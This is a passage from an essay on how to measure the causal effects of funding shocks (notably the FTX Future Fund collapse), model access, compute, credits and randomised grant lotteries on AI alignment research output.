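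Investigators also have to decide whether an outcome counts as alignment. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that could browse the web, attracted several alignment researchers, partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. According to Ngo, ChatGPT later reused much of WebGPT's code. Counting WebGPT only as alignment research would hide the effect Ngo is complaining about. It would be better to record separately each project's later uses in safety and in more capable products, and to have people who don't know which group is being studied classify them.

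Interviews can fill some of the gaps, but former employees may not be free to talk. Kahn reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing their shares unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company, though Altman said the company was changing these terms. A company could provide better evidence by giving an outside auditor a dated list of its internal projects, including abandoned ones. The auditor could publish yearly totals by topic without revealing the projects' contents, and investigators would then know whether a fall in papers meant less research or only less publication.

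## Funding shocks, model access and planned allocation in alignment research

A team leader's resignation mainly harms one organisation, but the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 threatened the income of dozens of AI researchers and groups at once, for reasons unrelated to their work. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave money away through several channels, including the Future Fund, which launched in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. By the middle of that year, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth about $20 million, concerned AI. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants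 it had committed.

### What alignment research lost

The best-known figure overstates how much funding AI organisations lost when FTX collapsed. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, citing New York Times reporting, says FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. But Anthropic had already received $500 million of that, which leaves roughly $30 million for the others.

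Some recipients never got their money. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reports that a doctoral student at Cambridge left his programme because of this. Others had been paid but gave the money back. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, had received $1.25 million earlier in 2022. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) explains that the centre had not spent most of the money, thought it morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. By 2024 ARC had returned the grant, minus expenses.

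The foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave ARC the same sum over two years. It dates the grant to November 2022 but doesn't describe it as a replacement. ARC ended up $1.25 million worse off if Open Philanthropy would have made the grant anyway, but lost almost nothing if the collapse prompted the grant.

BERI, a charity that supports university researchers working on existential risk, returned all its FTX money in a settlement. Effective Ventures, which housed several charities and funds, also settled. Its American arm repaid about $22 million, and its British arm repaid about $4.2 million, according to a regulator's statement quoted in *habryka's quick takes*. About $750,000 of the American money had been meant for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to people entering alignment research, but Effective Ventures confirmed that ordinary donations to that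 fund would not be used for the repayment. An organisation's repayment therefore did not necessarily reduce what researchers received. Nover's *Hard Numbers* reported that in 2023 FTX's new managers were also looking into recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety.

Compiling a list of lost alignment grants would require more than these cases. An investigator would have to start from the Future Fund's public records, then find out from recipients and court filings which grants it had paid, when it paid them, and which recipients later returned money.

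### Comparing paid grants with unpaid ones

The best comparison is probably between people the Future Fund had paid by the time it collapsed and people it had approved but not yet paid. Both groups had passed the same selection. Most of the AI grants came from more than 100 outside advisers, called regrantors, who had their own budgets. Staff usually reviewed their proposals within 72 hours, so a researcher could have lost the money just because their adviser sent in the proposal a few weeks later. Advisers may have proposed their favourite projects first, so the investigator should compare grants approved at about the same time.

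Bankruptcy law offers an imperfect second comparison, because people paid before its cutoff for reclaiming payments lost money too. The Deep Dive explains that a bankrupt company can demand the return of payments made in the 90 days before it filed, which for FTX means from mid-August. Recipients paid just before that date should have been safer than those paid just after, but Effective Ventures gave back what it had received throughout 2022.

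Researchers with grants from Open Philanthropy are an imperfect comparison group, because the collapse affected them too. More applicants wanted Open Philanthropy's money, and it paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how far to raise its standards. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy's available assets also lost almost half their value during 2022. Only about 40 per cent of its recent spending on long-term risks would have clearly met the new standard. If its grantees cut back too, comparing them with the Future Fund's grantees would understate the damage.

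In that review, Open Philanthropy sorted past grants, including some made by FTX's funds, into tiers to set the new standard. If it released the tiers, a researcher might be able to match grantees of the two funders whom the same assessors had judged equally promising.

Comparing the same researchers before and after FTX's collapse would not isolate the effect of losing its grants, because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy filing. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, rose from 2 per cent of those accepted at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 10 per cent in 2023 and 35 per cent in 2024. A group that lost its grant could therefore have published more than before, but less than it would have with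 the money.

Subtracting the growth of groups that kept their grants works only if ChatGPT would have helped them as much as the groups that lost theirs. That is doubtful if one funder mainly supported newcomers, who can change topic quickly, and the other supported established organisations. The Future Fund's 30 grants on biological risks and recovery from catastrophe provide a check, because ChatGPT changed those fields much less. If recipients there who weren't paid fell behind those who were by about as much as in alignment, the missing money is the more likely cause.

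With only 76 AI grants, a study could miss all but large effects. If half of the grants had gone unpaid, the formula used for near-miss studies implies that an investigator could reliably detect a difference between paid and unpaid recipients only if the shares still in the field differed by at least about 31 percentage points.

### Allowing for replacement money

Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost FTX grants to apply for its own funding. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* warned that the funder would judge applications by its usual standard and might reject a sizeable fraction, although it would give some weight to stability. Open Philanthropy also spent $753,162 on career-transition plans for individual grantees. Some of that money may have helped people leave the field, so an investigator should not assume that it replaced research grants.

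Comparing those Open Philanthropy rescued with those it didn't would be misleading, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to rescue. In this invented example, the Future Fund had promised everyone a grant of the same size, and half of the unpaid group found replacement funding for the full amount.

| | Still in the field after 18 months |
|---|---|
| Paid by the Future Fund | 60% |
| Unpaid, all | 50% |
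| Unpaid, found a replacement | 70% |
| Unpaid, found none | 30% |

The last two rows differ by 40 points, partly because the stronger applicants found replacements. Comparing everyone paid with everyone unpaid avoids this selection and gives a gap of 10 points. Since only half of the unpaid group went without a grant, the effect of a grant is 10/0.5 = 20 points. Waldinger used the same division for the Nazi dismissals, and it works only if the broken promise affected people solely through money. But months of uncertainty might have driven some away even if they later found a replacement. Recipients who set their grants aside, as ARC did, also had less usable money than the payment records suggest.

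### Releases of models and tools

Alignment researchers may only need to send a chatbot questions to test whether it deceives people, but to study its internal computations, they need its weights, the numbers it learned during training. Companies publish the weights of open-weight models for anyone to download, and provide closed models only through their own servers.

The release of a powerful open-weight model should help interpretability research more than research that relies on prompting a model. An investigator could use earlier papers to estimate each researcher's exposure to the release, as Borjas and Doran did for American mathematicians, and test whether the more exposed researchers gained. This comparison could mislead because companies choose when to release models, and interpretability might have been growing faster anyway.

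A new research tool that works on only some models allows a closer comparison. Suppose a laboratory publishes tools for examining the internal computations of one open-weight model but not of another of similar size and age. The investigator could compare later interpretability papers on the two models, much as Murray and colleagues compared papers on different laboratory mice. The estimate of the tools' effect would be too high if the laboratory picked the model it expected to become popular, or if researchers moved from one model to the other. To check for such movement, the investigator should see whether the total number of papers on both models rose.

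### Computing power, credits and correlation

Recent studies have much larger samples than any of these events could provide, but they measure correlations. Hao and colleagues found that researchers with more access to GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, had more papers accepted and were cited more. The correlation with citations was modest for the number of GPUs and stronger for their total processing speed.

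Only 17 per cent of the papers reported how many GPUs they had used. Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the first author's own account for 140 papers, and the two agreed for 39 per cent of them. For another 46 per cent, the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often because some experiments were left out of the paper. They also collected rejected and withdrawn papers from only one of the eight conferences, so the claim about acceptance is hard to support for the other seven.

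Even perfect records would not show that GPUs caused the success, because well-funded laboratories also have well-known researchers and useful contacts, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. Accepted papers used 46 GPUs on average, but the median was four, so a few very large projects raise the average and many publishable projects need little computing power. Giving a small group more GPUs could have a large effect on one kind of project and close to none on another.

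Companies also give researchers credits to spend on cloud computing or on the companies' own models. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, examined 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite at least one of 590 AI models. They used language models to identify funders and judge whether each paper built on a model, used it unchanged or only mentioned it. Papers that acknowledged industry credits were less likely than others to rely on open-weight models, and no more likely to use or build on any model. Papers with donated hardware or time on high-performance computers more often built on models, and more often relied on open ones.

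Scientists may choose a closed model before they receive credits, because those who already plan to study a company's closed model have the best reason to ask for its credits. Trišović and Sivaloganathan describe their results as associations, and treat the idea that credits steer scientists towards closed models as one possible interpretation. They measured the kind of work scientists did, so their results provide little evidence on whether credits increased its amount or quality. Their results are also harder to apply to alignment because they group philanthropic foundations with companies. Google, which sells AI models, is in the same category as Open Philanthropy, which pays people to study the dangers of those models.

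### Whether a short suspension could affect research

Researchers who rely on a closed model can lose it suddenly, as Italian users of ChatGPT did in 2023. An investigator has to know who lost access and why before treating such an event as a natural experiment. If a company withdraws a model because researchers have found a dangerous flaw in it, the discovery itself will probably increase research on that flaw. If the company withdraws the model from everyone, the only comparison group is people who were using something else.

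The length of the interruption matters too. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey took 123 days. An 18-day suspension would cover 15 per cent of such a project and 5 per cent of a year. If every affected project stopped completely for those 18 days, the year's output would fall by at most about 5 per cent. The smallest fall that a study of 452 deaths could reliably detect is 8 per cent.

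Most projects would continue. Among papers with no identified funding, Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that 83 per cent relied mainly on a model with downloadable weights. If the other 17 per cent all used closed models, and a third of those used the suspended one, total output would fall by about 0.17 × ⅓ × 5 = 0.3 per cent. The fall could be larger for alignment researchers, who often want to study the newest models, and for anyone who uses the suspended model to write code. Such a short gap would barely show up in counts of papers, so an investigator would need daily records of experiments or code, like those in the studies of the Italian ban.

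### A randomised experiment on 31,020 papers

Researchers can run an experiment instead of waiting for an accident if the people who control a resource are willing to allocate some of it at random. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, did this with AI feedback on scientific papers. They took 34,340 preprints posted on arXiv between January and June 2024 and randomly chose, within each of 150 fields, which to give feedback. A language model reviewed each chosen paper, suggested other titles and checked the grammar. Each chosen paper's authors received an email with a private link to the results, and the other papers' authors received nothing.

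Authors had already revised about 10 per cent of the papers by the time the emails went out. Wang and colleagues excluded these papers from both groups, because feedback on the first version could not have caused revisions that had already happened. This left 15,542 papers with feedback and 15,478 without.

Over the next month, papers with feedback had 0.005 more revisions each, which is one extra revision for every 200 papers, or about 78 in total. This was a rise of 12.55 per cent, which implies a starting rate of about 0.04. The feedback also seems to have made authors slightly more likely to use AI later. Among those whose earlier writing showed little sign of it, a detection program attributed to AI 15.0 per cent of the text in later abstracts from the feedback group and 14.2 per cent from the other group.

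Random assignment removes the need to assume parallel trends, but it doesn't show why authors made the extra revisions or whether those revisions improved the papers. The comparison group received no email, so some authors may have revised simply because the email reminded them that someone had noticed their paper. Wang and colleagues considered sending emails without feedback, but feared that authors would dismiss them as spam. The estimate also includes authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback is probably larger.

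An alignment funder could copy several parts of this design. Wang and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics board, fixed the groups in advance, and measured outcomes from public records, so nobody could drop out by ignoring a survey. Their task was easier than a funder's would be, because the feedback took little effort to produce and nobody had applied for it. They also needed about 31,000 papers to detect a small effect. A grant or fellowship should have a much larger effect than one email, but it reaches far fewer people.

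### Lotteries and waiting lists

A funder can allocate grants partly by chance and still use its reviewers' judgments. It accepts the applicants they rate clearly strongest, rejects the clearly weakest and holds a lottery among those they rate equally. For example, a programme with 30 places might admit 22 people outright and draw the other eight from 16 applicants. Thirteen such rounds, spread over several programmes, would give 104 winners and 104 losers, enough to detect a difference of about 19 percentage points. A near-miss regression would need about four times as many people to detect the same difference.

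Investigators must compare winners with losers from the same draw. Suppose that grants have no effect, and that eight of ten applicants win in one draw and two of ten in another. In the first draw, 60 per cent of both winners and losers enter the field, and in the second only 20 per cent of each do. If the investigator pools the draws, 52 per cent of winners and 28 per cent of losers enter the field, a gap of 24 points, even though there is no gap within either draw.

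Computing power and model access suit a waiting list, where everyone who qualifies eventually gets the resource and a random draw decides who goes first. A company with enough credits for 40 groups at a time could start 40 in January and another 40 in July, then compare the two sets at the end of June. Six months is long enough for many projects, given the median of 123 days. But groups that know they will get credits in July may put off their experiments until then, which would make early access look more valuable than it is. To check for this, the company could ask every group for its planned schedule before the draw and see whether the waiting groups fell behind it.

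Funders that refuse to randomise should still record each reviewer's score, the final ranking, the cutoff and any decision that overrode it, and ask applicants for permission to follow their careers. The Future Fund's open call received over 1,700 applications and funded 69, so it must have had many near misses. The fund also partly randomised which advisers received their own budgets and which could only recommend grants. If those records survive, an investigator could still compare the projects the two groups chose.

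Whatever the design, the investigator should publish the plan before seeing any results, so that a programme cannot run the analysis privately and release it only if it is flattering. People who don't know which applicants won should record the outcomes.

### Whether randomising wastes talent

The representative of the MATS training programme objected that randomising admissions could produce a weaker cohort when time is short. That is a strong objection to randomising every place, but a draw among applicants whom reviewers cannot tell apart would weaken the cohort very little. In the programme above, suppose that the top eight of the 16 applicants in the draw score an average of 0.3 points higher than the bottom eight on a ten-point scale. Choosing eight at random instead of the top eight then lowers the average score of those admitted by 0.15 points. If each point raises the chance of a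 productive career by five percentage points, the programme loses an average of 8 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.06 productive researchers a round. Anyone who seems exceptional gets in without a draw, and nobody starts later than usual.

The reply doesn't help when mentors insist that no two candidates are equal, because then there is no group of equal candidates to draw from. Some applicants would also resent losing a place by chance, although a programme can explain the rules beforehand and certify that those who lost met its standard. The delay before results arrive is harder to deal with. The MATS representative said that the programme's most important results usually appear 6 to 18 months after it ends. A funder that expects to make its most important decisions within a year should therefore start with stored scores from past rounds, whose outcomes already exist.

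### Ranking the designs

The table ranks the main designs by how convincingly they could establish cause and effect in alignment research. Records of rival projects rank low because they depend on people's memories and on judgements about which projects are comparable. They are still worth collecting because they are the only design in the table that can estimate how long a result would have taken to appear without the people who found it.

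| Design | Credibility | Number of units | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among equally rated applicants | High | About 100 winners and 100 losers to detect a 19-point gap | Low, but results take a year or more | What does a grant or place do for applicants near the line? |
| Access to computing power or models in random order | High until the waiting group starts | Dozens of groups per round | Low if supply is already limited | What does access add within a few months? |
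| Near misses from stored scores | Fairly high | About 400 on each side to detect a 19-point gap | Low | What did past grants or places do for applicants near the line? |
| Paid and unpaid Future Fund grants | Moderate | A few dozen on each side at most | Moderate, for interviews and court records | What happens when promised money disappears? |
| Research tool that works on only some open models | Moderate | Several models and their later papers | Low | How much research does the tool make possible? |
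| Closure of a team or institute | Fairly low | One event and about 20 comparison teams | Moderate | What happens to the team's topic? |
| Dated records of rival projects | Fairly low | A few rivals for each result | High, for interviews and private records | How long would the result have been delayed? |
| Short suspension of a model | Low for papers, better for daily activity | One event and many users | Low if users share their logs | How much does daily work depend on that model? |
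| Correlation between resources and output | Low | Thousands of papers | Low | Which researchers have more resources, and what do they publish? |
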